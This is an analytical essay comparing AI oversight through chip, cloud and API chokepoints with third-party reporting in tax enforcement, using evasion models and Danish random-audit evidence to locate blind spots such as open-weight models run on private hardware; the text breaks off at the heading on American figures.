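# AI oversight through chokepoints, and what tax enforcement shows about its blind spots

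## Third-party reports in tax and possible reporters in AI

A tax authority can learn about a person's income from that person or from somebody else who took part in the payment. In the United States, an employer files a yearly form that gives the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, the wage of each employee. The employee then files a tax return that should show the same wage. If the return shows a smaller one, the IRS already has the larger figure on file. A self-employed tradesman who fits kitchens for cash also files a return, but his customers send the IRS nothing. In its 2026 instructions, the IRS tells payers to report only what they pay in the course of a trade or business, and adds, "Personal payments are not reportable." A household that pays for a new kitchen therefore doesn't have to file a form. Nolo's *When Do You Need to File Form 1099-NEC?* explains this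 rule for people who hire contractors. The IRS knows only about the cash the tradesman reports, unless it audits him.

The employer's form is a *third-party report*, meaning information about a person's activity that someone else sends to the authority. The tradesman's return is a *self-report*, meaning information that only the person or company concerned supplies. *Matching* means comparing the two to find differences. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted fifty types of form that carry third-party reports on individuals, and described how the IRS picks out mismatches with tax returns for possible review or enforcement. Employers also use *withholding*, which means they deduct tax from wages and pay it over before the income reaches the employee. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) estimates that people misreport 1 percent of wages, which are subject to both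 third-party reports and withholding, and 55 percent of non-farm proprietors' income, about which others report little or nothing.

Under many plans for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), a government would learn what AI developers and users do from the companies that sell them chips, computing time or access to a model. Such plans need a *chokepoint*, a place in a supply chain where many users must go through a few companies. Policy writers often use the word for a place where a state can cut off a rival, as an essay in Just Security does when it discusses US export controls on semiconductors. A state can also use a chokepoint to monitor activity, and this use resembles tax reporting. In one respect, AI looks easier to oversee than tax. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are far fewer firms able to supply computing for the most advanced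 models than banks that already check their customers' identities.

### The AI supply chain

The chain starts with specialised chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Firms such as Nvidia design the chips and sell them, often inside finished servers, to the companies that run data centres.

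A data centre for advanced AI holds tens of thousands of these chips and the power supply and cooling they need. Building one costs so much that many AI developers instead use cloud computing, which means they use a provider's machines over the internet and pay according to usage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest providers. Some developers run their own data centres, and some providers develop their own models, so the developer and the provider can be the same company.

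Developers need the chips first for *training*. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts using an enormous body of examples until the model performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Once that total passes 10²⁵, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. *Inference* is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of training, but a popular model produces answers all day for millions of people.

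Reporting that covers only training can miss a good deal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) compares the computing thresholds in EU, US and UK instruments and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Developers can trade training computation for inference computation. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length before it answers.

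A developer can offer a trained model to users in two ways. It can keep the weights on computers it controls and sell *API access* (API stands for application programming interface), which lets users' software send requests to the model and receive answers over the internet. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter this *open-weight model* without further contact with the developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptical observers placed it roughly level with the best public models of early 2026.

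Another company often stands between a model and the person who uses it. Ansari treats the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it to others and the user who sends the queries as separate roles. For example, a shop might build a customer-service assistant on a model it reaches through an API. The model provider then has a record of the shop's account but may not know who is typing.

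### Five activities and their records

An overseer might want to know about five activities along this chain: buying chips, renting cloud computing, calling a model through an API, running an open-weight model on one's own hardware, and a developer's *in-house work*, meaning the training, testing and use of its own models within the company. The table shows who holds a record of each activity, apart from whoever carries it out.

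| Activity | Who else holds a record | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The seller | Buyer, type and number of chips |
| Renting cloud computing | The cloud provider | Account, hardware, amount of computation |
| Calling an API | The model provider | Account, requests, amount of use |
| Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware | Nobody, for the use itself | Others may see the chip purchase, the download or the electricity bill |
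| In-house work | The cloud provider if the developer rents; nobody if it owns its data centres | At most the amount and broad type of computation |

A cloud provider needs records to bill its customers. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider could probably use billing data and basic technical data on its hardware to distinguish a large training run from inference and work out how much computation the run took. It could not find out what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's own code and data. Unlike the wage form, which contains the number the tax authority wants, a cloud bill contains only a proxy for what an AI regulator wants to know, and sometimes that proxy will be poor.

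API providers see more of what people do, but in much smaller pieces. Ansari found that all four vendors in the study, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already identify accounts, trace requests and record usage for each request in their commercial services. The difficulty is volume. Customers who rent machines for a big training run are large and easy to identify, whereas API requests arrive in great numbers and often come from other software.

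When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the chip seller knows about the purchase and the electricity company knows about the consumption, but neither knows what the owner runs. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, face the same problem in choosing what to tax. A tax base has to be verifiable from records. Utilities measure electricity, but separating out the electricity used for AI is much harder.

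A developer that owns its data centres has no separate compute provider to report on it. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as a provider itself, so that it could not escape a duty by labelling its use internal. This closes a legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on itself. Even where developer and provider are separate companies, the provider may not be fully independent, since the leading developers have close partnerships with cloud providers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

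### From a record to its use

A chokepoint works only if four conditions hold: a record of the event exists, someone keeps it, someone sends it to the government, and the government acts on it.

A company that makes records only for its own purposes may not keep them for long. Cloud providers store usage data for billing and for managing their machines, and they have a business reason to keep it only while they need it for those purposes. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed making record-keeping mandatory. Above a set amount of computing, providers would have to keep records, carry out *know-your-customer checks* (establishing who a customer is and who controls that customer), and report high-risk customers to the government.

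A payment platform keeps a record of every payment it handles for a seller, but it must send the IRS a form only when the seller's payments exceed $20,000 and number more than 200. In 2021 Congress lowered the threshold to $600. Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration* recounts that the IRS delayed the change and the tax law of 2025 undid it. The National Taxpayers Union's *The Growth of Third-Party Tax Reporting to the Internal Revenue Service*, a critical account by an advocacy group, reports that even a temporary threshold of $5,000 produced 44 million new forms, against 16 million before. The platforms could already see these payments, so the lower threshold changed only their duty to report them.

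Heim and colleagues draw this line for cloud providers too. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep its records and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but that a regulator might require a report on a large training run before it suspects anything. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set out to require such reports about foreign customers, but the government has since revoked it. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that forcing cloud providers to open up user data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly where users have encrypted that data.

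*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments seek voluntary cooperation alongside legal duties, and credits the duties with securing broad compliance. That may be too optimistic, because a legal duty to report does not guarantee that reports arrive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

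An agency also has to be able to use the reports it receives. The IRS received about 4.57 billion third-party reports in 2024, around thirteen for every person in the country, according to the National Taxpayers Union's compilation of official figures, and GAO found that the agency's ability to process and use them was limited. Matching also requires two reports of the same quantity. A wage form and a tax return, for example, both state a person's wages for the year in dollars. The closest AI equivalent is probably a training run near a legal threshold, where a regulator could compare the cloud provider's estimate of the computation with the developer's own figure. Most API users don't report their own use, so a regulator would have to decide from the provider's log alone what deserved attention. That is closer to how banks look for suspicious transfers than to how the IRS checks wages.

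### An argument by analogy

People report income far more accurately when someone else reports it too. Some AI activities have an outside reporter and others have none, so by analogy a regulator should expect self-reports to be least reliable where nobody else holds a record. The analogy depends on whether AI companies and users respond to being visible in the way taxpayers do. There is some reason to think they do. Heim and colleagues warn that companies' own reports about advanced AI may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. But a developer's gain from leaving something out of a safety disclosure is much harder to value than a taxpayer's gain from understating income, which is a known sum of money. Tax authorities can also estimate how much people conceal, because they audit samples of returns. Without comparable audits in AI, nobody can calculate a misreporting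 rate there.

Several writers have come close to this comparison. In *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on audits of algorithms, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use two sentences on the tax evidence to support the point that third-party reporting works best when the third parties have good information. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process. Cloud providers would log token use, and tax authorities would check developers' figures against the logs. They concede that companies running models on their own machines have no such intermediary, so the proposal has the same blind spot as matching in tax enforcement. However, its purpose is to tax AI, and it doesn't use compliance data. Ansari looks for lessons in money-laundering controls, drug safety and aviation, but not in tax. No published study appears to have used the measured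 misreporting rates for different kinds of income to work out what they would imply for AI oversight.

Withholding is the part of the tax system that is hardest to apply to AI. An employer can deduct tax from wages and send it to the state, but a cloud provider has nothing comparable to deduct when the state wants information. The nearest equivalent is refusing to serve a customer who breaks the rules, which Heim and colleagues list among the things a provider could do. The IRS finds compliance higher where third parties report and higher again where they also withhold, so the 1 percent figure for wages would make a scheme based only on reports look better than it should. Interest and dividends, which banks and companies report but usually pay out in full, are a better comparison for reports from cloud providers.

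## Theory: why a second report deters evasion

A saver whose bank pays her interest in full could leave it off her tax return, but the bank's report to the tax authority makes that a bad bet. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972), the paper on which most later theory builds, models evasion without such a report. It treats evasion as a gamble by a taxpayer who alone knows what she earned.

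### Evasion as a gamble

In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo later compared the taxpayer's choice to one between two investments. Income she reports is like a safe asset, because she knows what tax she will pay on it. Income she hides is like a risky asset, because she pays nothing on it if the authority never finds out and a penalty rate above the normal tax rate if it does. She weighs the two outcomes by their probabilities and, because she dislikes risk, gives more weight to a possible loss than to an equal gain.

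Let τ be the tax rate, p the chance of detection and f the penalty rate, meaning everything she pays on a unit of hidden income once the authority finds it, the original tax included. Hiding a unit saves her τ and costs her pf on average. She will therefore hide something whenever

τ > pf.

The taxpayer's dislike of risk affects how much she hides, but it can't bring the amount down to zero as long as hiding income pays on average, since she can always make the gamble smaller. A higher chance of detection or a higher penalty rate makes her hide less. The effect of a higher tax rate is unclear, because it makes hiding more profitable but also leaves her poorer and so perhaps more careful.

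Real tax systems easily meet this condition for evasion to pay. In Sandmo's example, where the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is at least one half. Realistic audit rates are well below one in ten. According to the model, nearly everyone should be hiding income, yet compliance in rich countries is high. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) quotes a 1998 survey by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, which concluded that the model "greatly over-predicts noncompliance."

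Sandmo considers several reasons why people may not evade more. They may overestimate how common audits are, or they may fear disgrace. They may also have a bad conscience about cheating, which works like an extra tax on evasion, so τ must exceed pf by more before they start.

A Protestant church district in Bavaria gives a rough idea of how many people pay a tax from conscience alone. Its members owe up to about 100 euros a year and work out the amount themselves. The church has a legal right to check their figures but never uses it. According to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary from J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials of public policy, 21 percent paid what they owed or more, and most of the rest paid nothing. A purely calculating taxpayer who knew that nobody checked would pay nothing, so the gamble model can't explain the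 members who paid in full. But if only a fifth of members pay in full without checks, conscience probably can't account for compliance with ordinary income tax, though few of these members attend services and they may feel less bound by this tax than by others. Evasion fell when researchers sent letters that stressed possible enforcement.

Sandmo's simplest answer is that employers report wages, so the probability of detection, p, is practically 1 for wage income, whatever the audit rate.

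### Detection when somebody else reports

Kleven and colleagues build that answer into their model. They assume a taxpayer who cares only about her average outcome, not risk, which makes their task harder because such a person is more willing to gamble than most. They also let the chance of detection depend on how much she hides.

Write e for the income she hides and p(e) for the chance that the authority detects it. If it does, she pays the evaded tax plus a penalty, and θ is that penalty as a share of the evaded tax. (The penalty rate f of the older model therefore equals τ(1+θ).) Her expected gain from hiding e is

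τe − p(e)(1+θ)τe.

Now let her hide one more unit. She saves τ in tax. On that unit she can expect to pay back p(1+θ)τ. Hiding more also raises the chance of detection on everything she has hidden already, which costs her a further (dp/de)·e·(1+θ)τ, where dp/de is the rise in p from one more hidden unit. She stops where the saving equals the two costs. After dividing by τ, this gives

p(1+θ) + (dp/de)·e·(1+θ) = 1.

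The second term becomes easier to read with one more symbol. Let ε = (dp/de)·(e/p). This is the elasticity of detection, the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when hidden income rises by 1 percent. The condition is then

p(1+θ)(1+ε) = 1.

The left side is the expected cost of evading one more dollar of tax, and the right side is the dollar saved. The tax rate cancels because the saving and the penalty are both proportional to it.

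The older reasoning in effect set ε at zero. With a detection chance of 5 percent and a penalty of 50 percent, p(1+θ) is only 0.075, so the taxpayer should hide much more unless ε is about 12, meaning that hiding 1 percent more raises her chance of detection by 12 percent. Under ordinary audits the chance of detection doesn't rise that sharply, but under matching it does at one particular point.

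To find that point, imagine a taxpayer who starts by declaring nothing and then declares more and more of her income. She first declares the income that her employer and bank have reported, because it is the hardest to hide. Until she has declared all of it, her return contradicts their forms and the chance of detection stays close to 1. The chance then drops steeply and stays close to zero, because only she knows about the remaining income. She stops declaring just past the drop, so she declares the income that third parties report and hides almost all of the rest.

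At the point where she stops, p is low, as the audit statistics suggest, but ε is very large because hiding one more unit of income would contradict a form. So people can report their wages honestly when audits are rare, even if conscience plays no part. The model also implies that more audits and higher penalties should change how people report self-reported income but have little effect on the rest. The random audits that Kleven and colleagues analysed in Denmark fit this pattern.

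### A taxpayer with an income of 100

Suppose a taxpayer has an income of 100, faces a tax rate of 40 percent, and pays a penalty of 50 percent of the evaded tax if she is caught. The chance of detection is 5 percent for self-reported income and 98 percent for income that a third party also reports. For simplicity, assume these chances don't depend on how much of each kind she hides.

Hiding one unit of self-reported income gains her 0.40 × (1 − 0.05 × 1.5), or 0.37. Hiding one unit that her employer also reports gains her 0.40 × (1 − 0.98 × 1.5), which is a loss of 0.188. She hides all of the first kind and none of the second. What this costs the state depends on how her income divides between the two:

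| | 95 reported by others, 5 by her alone | 50 reported by others, 50 by her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Income she hides | 5 | 50 |
| Tax she evades, out of 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Her expected gain after penalties | 1.85 | 18.5 |

Her character, the penalties and the risk of an audit are the same in both columns. A statistician comparing two countries made up of such people might mistakenly conclude that the tenfold difference arose because people in one country were more honest.

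With a 50 percent penalty, evasion stops paying once the chance of detection passes two-thirds, so a third-party report doesn't have to be perfect. Under these assumptions, a provider that caught seven cases in ten would deter a calculating customer. Without the report, doubling the audit rate would raise detection from 5 to 10 percent but cut the gain from hiding a unit only from 0.37 to 0.34. To deter the customer by fines alone at 5 percent detection, the state would need a penalty of more than nineteen times the evaded tax.

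Real people are less extreme than this taxpayer. Many declare income that nobody else reports, some out of conscience and some because a large gap would look odd to an auditor. The example is therefore more useful for predicting where evasion will concentrate than how much there will be.

### When the work can move

An economic model of this kind already exists for *distillation*, which means training a cheaper AI model on the answers of a stronger one. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) describe a competitor that buys answers from an established company for this purpose. Each batch of answers improves the copy less than the one before, while the chance that the company notices rises with the volume bought. That rising chance corresponds to ε. Sen and colleagues prove that when detection is reliable, some finite penalty deters distillation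 completely, whatever the established company charges. When detection is unreliable, they consider a commercial response instead, in which the company releases a cheaper distilled model of its own.

Their paper is a purely theoretical model of two firms. The detecting firm has its own reason to look, because the copy takes its customers, though it also earns fees from the competitor's purchases. By contrast, a cloud provider whose customer harms somebody else may lose very little by staying silent, and could lose the customer by speaking up.

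A larger difference from tax is that much AI work is easier to move. The simple tax models take the source of income as given, which is about right for many people. A nurse, for example, can't easily turn her hospital salary into cash that only she knows about. *Relocation* means moving an AI activity from a place where somebody reports it to one where nobody does, such as from a provider's API to an open-weight model on the user's own machines.

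Relocation enters the model as a cost, c, for each unit moved. The taxpayer in the earlier example has 95 units of wages and 5 of cash income. Suppose she can turn 20 units of her wages into cash work at a cost of 0.10 each, perhaps because cash customers take effort to find. Hiding a unit gains her 0.37, so she is still 0.27 ahead on each unit she moves. She now hides 25 units instead of 5, and evades 10 in tax instead of 2. The remaining 75 units of wages match her employer's form exactly, so an auditor who measured misreporting on wages would find none before or after the move. Similarly, a cloud provider's reports could be accurate even after the work that mattered most to a regulator had moved elsewhere.

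For AI, the equivalent of the tax saving is g, whatever an actor gains by avoiding oversight, after allowing for the small chance of detection in the new place. The actor moves when g is greater than c. The blind spot of a reporting scheme is therefore whatever useful capability can move at a tolerable cost. It could be much larger than the share of AI work that already takes place out of sight, because tighter reporting raises g. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that AI developers and other firms respond strategically to regulation, by shifting functions across organisational or national borders and replacing regulated practices with less visible ones. The paper treats this as normal behaviour under constraint but does not measure it.

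An estimate of c has to include the cost of using an open-weight model, even if downloading it is free. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which deals with the economics of finding software flaws with AI, points out that open weights replace API fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. It recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a fixed quality. That comparison is also right for relocation, because a weaker model that runs in private is only a substitute if it can do the job. If it can't, the lost quality is part of c.

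Much of this cost is fixed. A user first has to buy or find hardware and learn to run the model, and after that each answer is fairly cheap. An actor with n units of work and a fixed moving cost C will move if n × g is greater than C, so actors with a lot of work or a lot at stake are more likely to move. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly expects the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because these models take resources and expertise to run and adapt. It adds that cheap deployment reduces the effort needed to misuse open-weight models. So c isn't constant, and a scheme that covers nearly all dangerous work one year may cover less of it a few years later, even if the rules stay the same.

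Some users would move to private hardware even if they had no oversight to avoid. *Demystifying the Mythos* mentions firms that can't send private code to an outside API, and others that don't want to depend on a few providers. For them c is negative. A regulator therefore can't treat work on private hardware as a sign of concealment, just as a tax inspector can't assume that a plumber became self-employed to cheat.

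### What the 98 percent depends on

The high chance of detection in the example is an assumption. It holds only if the reporter is independent of the taxpayer, the two don't collude, somebody compares their reports, and the authority can impose a substantial penalty.

Independence is weakest where one company fills both roles. Only a model provider sees the whole process by which its model generates an answer, so outsiders can't verify its token count from the output alone. The cloud logs in Irwin and colleagues' token tax would let them check it, but the logs aren't an independent second report when the cloud provider and the model provider are the same company. In the theoretical model, p then falls from about 98 percent back towards the chance that an inspection finds the truth.

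Comparing the reports matters as much as receiving them. If a tax authority received every wage form but never looked at them, a taxpayer who realised this would gain 0.37 from hiding a unit of wages instead of losing 0.188. Comparing one figure also leaves others unchecked. Firms in Ecuador responded to matching partly by *offsetting*, which means correcting the figure that others report while changing one that nobody else reports.

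A second report makes detection likely in both tax and AI, but deterrence requires a much larger penalty in AI. At a detection chance of 98 percent, a penalty of just over 2 percent of the evaded tax is enough to make evasion unprofitable on average, because the authority also collects the tax itself (the 1 in the term 1+θ). An AI regulator that discovers an unreported training run has nothing similar to collect, and the developer still has the trained model and whatever it learned from making it. Unless the state can take that advantage away, the penalty at the same detection chance must be about 102 percent of what the developer gained.

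### Collusion in large and small firms

An employer and an employee could agree to report the same false wage. The two reports would match, so the authority would see nothing wrong. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) begin *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* by granting this old objection to third-party reporting. If everyone in a firm could promise never to talk, the firm would report no wages and nobody would pay tax.

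Their reply is that such promises are fragile in a large firm. A firm of any size needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees work with them. One may fall out with the boss, a new recruit may object, or somebody may show an inspector the wrong set of books by mistake. Let q be the chance that any one employee reveals the truth in one of these ways. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one of N employees does so is

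1 − (1−q)^N.

This chance rises towards certainty as N grows. With the 50 percent penalty of the earlier example, collusion stops paying once the chance passes two-thirds. If q is 1 percent, that happens at about 110 employees. A firm with ten employees runs a risk of about 10 percent, while a firm with 500 runs a risk of over 99 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but for any q above zero and any positive penalty, firms above some size do better to report honestly.

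Rewards for informers greatly reduce the number of people who can sustain a scheme. Suppose the state pays an informer a share δ of the money it recovers. Each person in the scheme must then get at least that share of the hidden income, or informing pays better than silence, so the scheme can include at most 1/δ people. The United States pays between 15 and 30 percent in big cases, and at 15 percent a scheme would break down with seven people. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez warn against taking such small numbers literally, because an informer may lose a job and friends as well as a share of the proceeds.

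Evidence from Norway suggests that the small-firm half of the argument holds. Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, in *Collusive tax evasion by employers and employees*, used random on-site audits among 2,462 firms. Firms that the authority chose for an audit afterwards reported 18 percent more in wages for their employees than the comparison group, and the effect was stronger in firms with few employees. Norwegian employers report wages to the state, so this was misreporting on income that the simple model treats as safe. The visits were fairly cheap, which is encouraging for checking the reporters as well as the people they report on.

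A large cloud provider looks like the kind of firm in which collusion breaks down. Its billing, engineering and finance staff all use the same usage records, and a false figure for a big customer would have to get past many of them. But while a provider needs to know how many machine-hours it sold, it can run its business without knowing who ultimately controls a customer or what the customer's model is for. There is therefore much more reason to trust the quantities in a provider's report than the rest of it.

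In a second version of the model, only participants know about the evasion, so even a large firm can sustain a scheme if it keeps the group small. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez think this describes corporate tax shelters, which a few accountants understand and which save a great deal of money per person who knows about them. A training run for an important customer might be similar. The provider and developer both have good security reasons to confine the details to a small team, which also reduces the number of people who could reveal a false report.

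A small reseller, which rents capacity from a large provider and sells it on, is closer to the ten-person firm. Few people see its records, and one customer may bring in much of its revenue. If the law required the reseller to report on its customers, its reports would be among the least reliable under this theory. This is an inference from tax enforcement, and nobody seems to have tested it on cloud companies. Similarly, firms that evade tax sometimes contract work out to small providers because those providers may not keep proper books.

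Value-added tax offers a partial remedy. Each business in a chain reports what it buys and sells, so a small firm can't easily misstate its trade with a large one, which keeps its own record. A large cloud provider likewise knows how many hours of computing a reseller took. A regulator could compare that figure with the total hours the reseller reports for its customers. This would reveal missing hours, but not a false customer name attached to the right number of hours.

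### Harms that add up and harms that need one actor

Even a scheme that met every condition would miss some cases, and those misses matter differently in tax than in AI oversight. In tax, the total harm is the sum of the lost revenue, and no single hidden cash payment threatens the treasury. If matching covers 99 percent of income and people hide all the rest, the state loses 1 percent of the tax, which a finance ministry can tolerate.

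Some of the AI harms that worry governments most, such as help with a biological weapon, could come from a single actor. Suppose that without oversight there would be 100 serious misuses, and that a reporting scheme stops each with a probability of 99 percent. The expected number falls from 100 to 1, and a government would be making a bad mistake if it rejected the scheme for being imperfect. But if the actors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A compliance rate that would be a great success in tax enforcement would therefore leave the government more likely than not to face the event it wanted to prevent. To get the chance of even one success below 5 percent, the scheme would have to stop each misuse with a probability of about 99.95 percent.

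Independence is a convenient assumption here. If the actors all depend on the same weakness, they will tend to succeed or fail together. For the same expected number of misuses, this raises the chance of a year with none and also the chance of a year with many.

The 1 percent that escapes is not a random sample, and the cost of moving makes this problem worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. A high c keeps casual users where providers can see them but does much less to hold someone who is determined and well funded. If 20 of the 100 would-be misusers can afford to move, a scheme that stops everyone else still leaves those 20, even if they are a tiny fraction of all AI users and official coverage is 99.9 percent.

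Many AI harms do add up, however, and the tax comparison works well for them, most clearly for fraud. A thousand phishing messages do roughly a thousand times the damage of one, so a scheme that prevents 99 percent of them prevents about 99 percent of the loss. Volume also makes an account conspicuous to an API provider, so the elasticity ε matters here. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that locally run models can produce text, images, audio and video in bulk without any detectable signature. Large fraud operations therefore have a reason to relocate, as well as the volume to spread the fixed cost over. Coverage of fraud should be measured in messages or money, not users. If one operation sends half of all fraudulent messages and moves to its own hardware, a scheme that still covers every other user misses half of the messages.

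## Random audits: compliance by source of income

A tax authority normally audits returns that look suspicious. In Denmark, a computer flags returns with unusual features, an examiner decides which of them to pursue, and about 4.2 percent of individual filers get an audit. The errors found in these audits are a poor guide to taxpayers in general, because the authority selected people who were likely to have made them. To estimate misreporting across the whole population, it has to audit a random sample, which will include many people whose returns look ordinary.

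### The Danish experiment

In 2007, the Danish tax authority studied random audits of 25,020 people it classed as employees, a group that included pensioners and the unemployed, and 17,764 self-employed people. It chose roughly half of them at random and examined every item on the returns they filed that spring for income earned in 2006. It didn't audit the other half, even where a return would normally have triggered an audit. Nobody knew when filing that an audit would follow, and the authority didn't tell the people it audited that they were part of a study. The audits used 21 percent of its audit resources for the year.

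Denmark's filing system made the results unusually precise. In March, the tax authority sends each taxpayer a return already filled in with what employers, banks and others have reported, and the taxpayer can change it until the start of May. Kleven and colleagues could therefore compare what a third party reported, what the taxpayer filed and what the auditor found for each item of income. For example, a client might report paying a consultant 100, while the consultant declares 80 and the auditor finds that she earned 130. The researchers would count 20 as under-reporting of third-party reported income and the other 30 as under-reporting of self-reported income.

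Weighted to match the population, the sample had an average net income of about 206,000 kroner, or $40,000. Third parties had reported 95 percent of it. Taxpayers under-reported that part by an average of 536 kroner, or 0.3 percent, and the remaining 10,000 kroner or so by 3,719, or 37 percent. The 5 percent of income that third parties had not reported thus accounted for 87 percent of the under-reporting that auditors found. Some people had also declared too much by mistake. After subtracting those errors, the auditors' corrections came to 1.8 percent of net income.

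These figures come from the 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 journal article, Kleven and colleagues give no percentages but describe the same pattern, with evasion "close to zero" for third-party reported income and "substantial" for self-reported income.

The 37 percent is a share of net income, which is what remains after deductions and losses. Taxpayers report many of those themselves. On average, they self-reported about 20,000 kroner of gains and 10,000 of deductions and losses, so the denominator is small. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the evasion. For self-reported gains alone, the rate is 15.8 percent, still more than sixty times the rate for gains that third parties report.

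| Kind of income | Under-reporting where a third party reports | Under-reporting where only the taxpayer reports |
|---|---|---|
| All net income | 0.3% | 36.9% |
| All gains, before deductions and losses | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Dividends and gains on shares | 0.8% | 14.9% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

### Two kinds of income in the same hands

Some people may become self-employed because they want to cheat on their taxes. A high misreporting rate on business income might then reflect the kind of person who runs a business, and have little to do with who reports the income. Comparing employees with the self-employed can't rule this out. Comparing two kinds of income that the same people earn is much more informative, because their general honesty is the same for both.

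The last row of the table shows that comparison. Payers, such as firms that hired independent contractors, reported about 11 percent of Danish self-employment income. The self-employed under-reported 0.9 percent of this income and 11.6 percent of the rest, although nobody withheld tax from either part. These are group averages, and people with reported contracts may differ somewhat from people who have only private customers. But the self-employed don't stand out in the other rows. Investors under-reported a larger share of their self-reported income from shares, and self-employment income accounted for only about a quarter of the under-reporting that auditors found.

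Kleven and colleagues also tested how well a taxpayer's characteristics predict whether an auditor will correct the return. Gender, age, marriage, church membership, home ownership, place of residence, size of employer and industry together explained about 2 percent of the variation. The presence and size of self-reported income, along with the computer's audit flags, explained about 17 percent. Among people with no flag, the chance of a correction was around 1 percent for those with no self-reported income and around 28 percent for those with more than 20,000 kroner of it. Most of the variation was unexplained, so conscience may still matter in ways that church membership and age don't capture.

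However, nobody assigned third-party reporting at random. Wages are simple to state, but calculating business profit requires judgements about expenses, so honest mistakes could explain some of the difference between the columns. Isolating the effect of reporting would require changing who reports an income without changing the income itself.

Withholding explains some of the low evasion on third-party reported income, but probably not most of it. The under-reporting rate was 0.2 percent where employers and others both reported income and deducted tax, and 2.1 percent where they only reported it. Since a cloud provider has no tax to deduct, 2.1 percent is the better Danish benchmark for reports on AI customers, though it is based on only about 3 percent of the gains that third parties reported.

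The size of the tax saving affected evasion much less than visibility did. In the simple detection model, the tax rate has no effect on evasion. The Danish data allow a rough test of this at an income of 318,700 kroner, where the tax on each further krone jumped to 62 percent. Nearly five times as many self-employed people reported incomes right at that threshold as slightly above or below it. The cluster shrank once auditors had corrected the returns. The part that disappeared was evasion, and the rest was mostly legal adjustment, perhaps with some evasion that the auditors missed. Kleven and colleagues estimate that when the share of extra income a self-employed person keeps rises by 1 percent, reported income rises by about 0.16 percent, and that only about 0.06 percentage points of this come from less evasion.

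### Past audits and warning letters

The experiment also tested, in two ways, the detection model's prediction that enforcement affects mainly self-reported income.

In the next tax year, reported net income rose by 2,554 kroner more among the people the authority had audited than among those it had not. This difference was 45 percent of the average correction from the audits themselves. Self-reported income accounted for 2,322 kroner of it and third-party reported income for 232, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The journal article's abstract reports "no effect" on third-party reported income, but that is a little too strong for the working paper's estimate, whose margin of error allows an effect of more than 1,000 kroner.

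The authority generally contacted people only when an examiner thought something needed correcting, and auditors corrected the net income of about 22 percent of the group. Most of the others probably never learned about the audit. The deterrent effect therefore seems to come from people who discovered that the authority could find what they had left out.

In the second test, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups about a month before the 2008 deadline. One third received a letter saying that the authority would certainly audit their return, one third a letter saying that it would audit half of the recipients, and one third no letter. Among employees without a letter, 13.4 percent changed the return that the authority had filled in for them. The letters raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the additional changes increased the tax due.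 The 50 percent letter led about one in a hundred recipients to correct their return upward, and the 100 percent letter about two. The effect was larger among people who had not been audited the year before, presumably because the others already expected detection after their audit.

Two in a hundred is a small response to a letter saying that an audit is certain. Most employees have little self-reported income to correct, and an auditor who opens a return may still have no way of finding a cash payment. The model depends on the probability of detection, which was far lower than the audit probability in the letters. The letters are also a weaker test than the earlier audits of whether enforcement affects only self-reported income. The response measured in the working paper is a change to a return that already contained the third-party figures, so there was little third-party-reported income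 left to correct.

Kleven and colleagues conclude that, because audits are so expensive, tax authorities would do better to spend on extending third-party reporting than on traditional audits of self-reported income. An AI regulator could follow that advice for cloud computing or API access, but not for models that people run on their own hardware.

### The American figures

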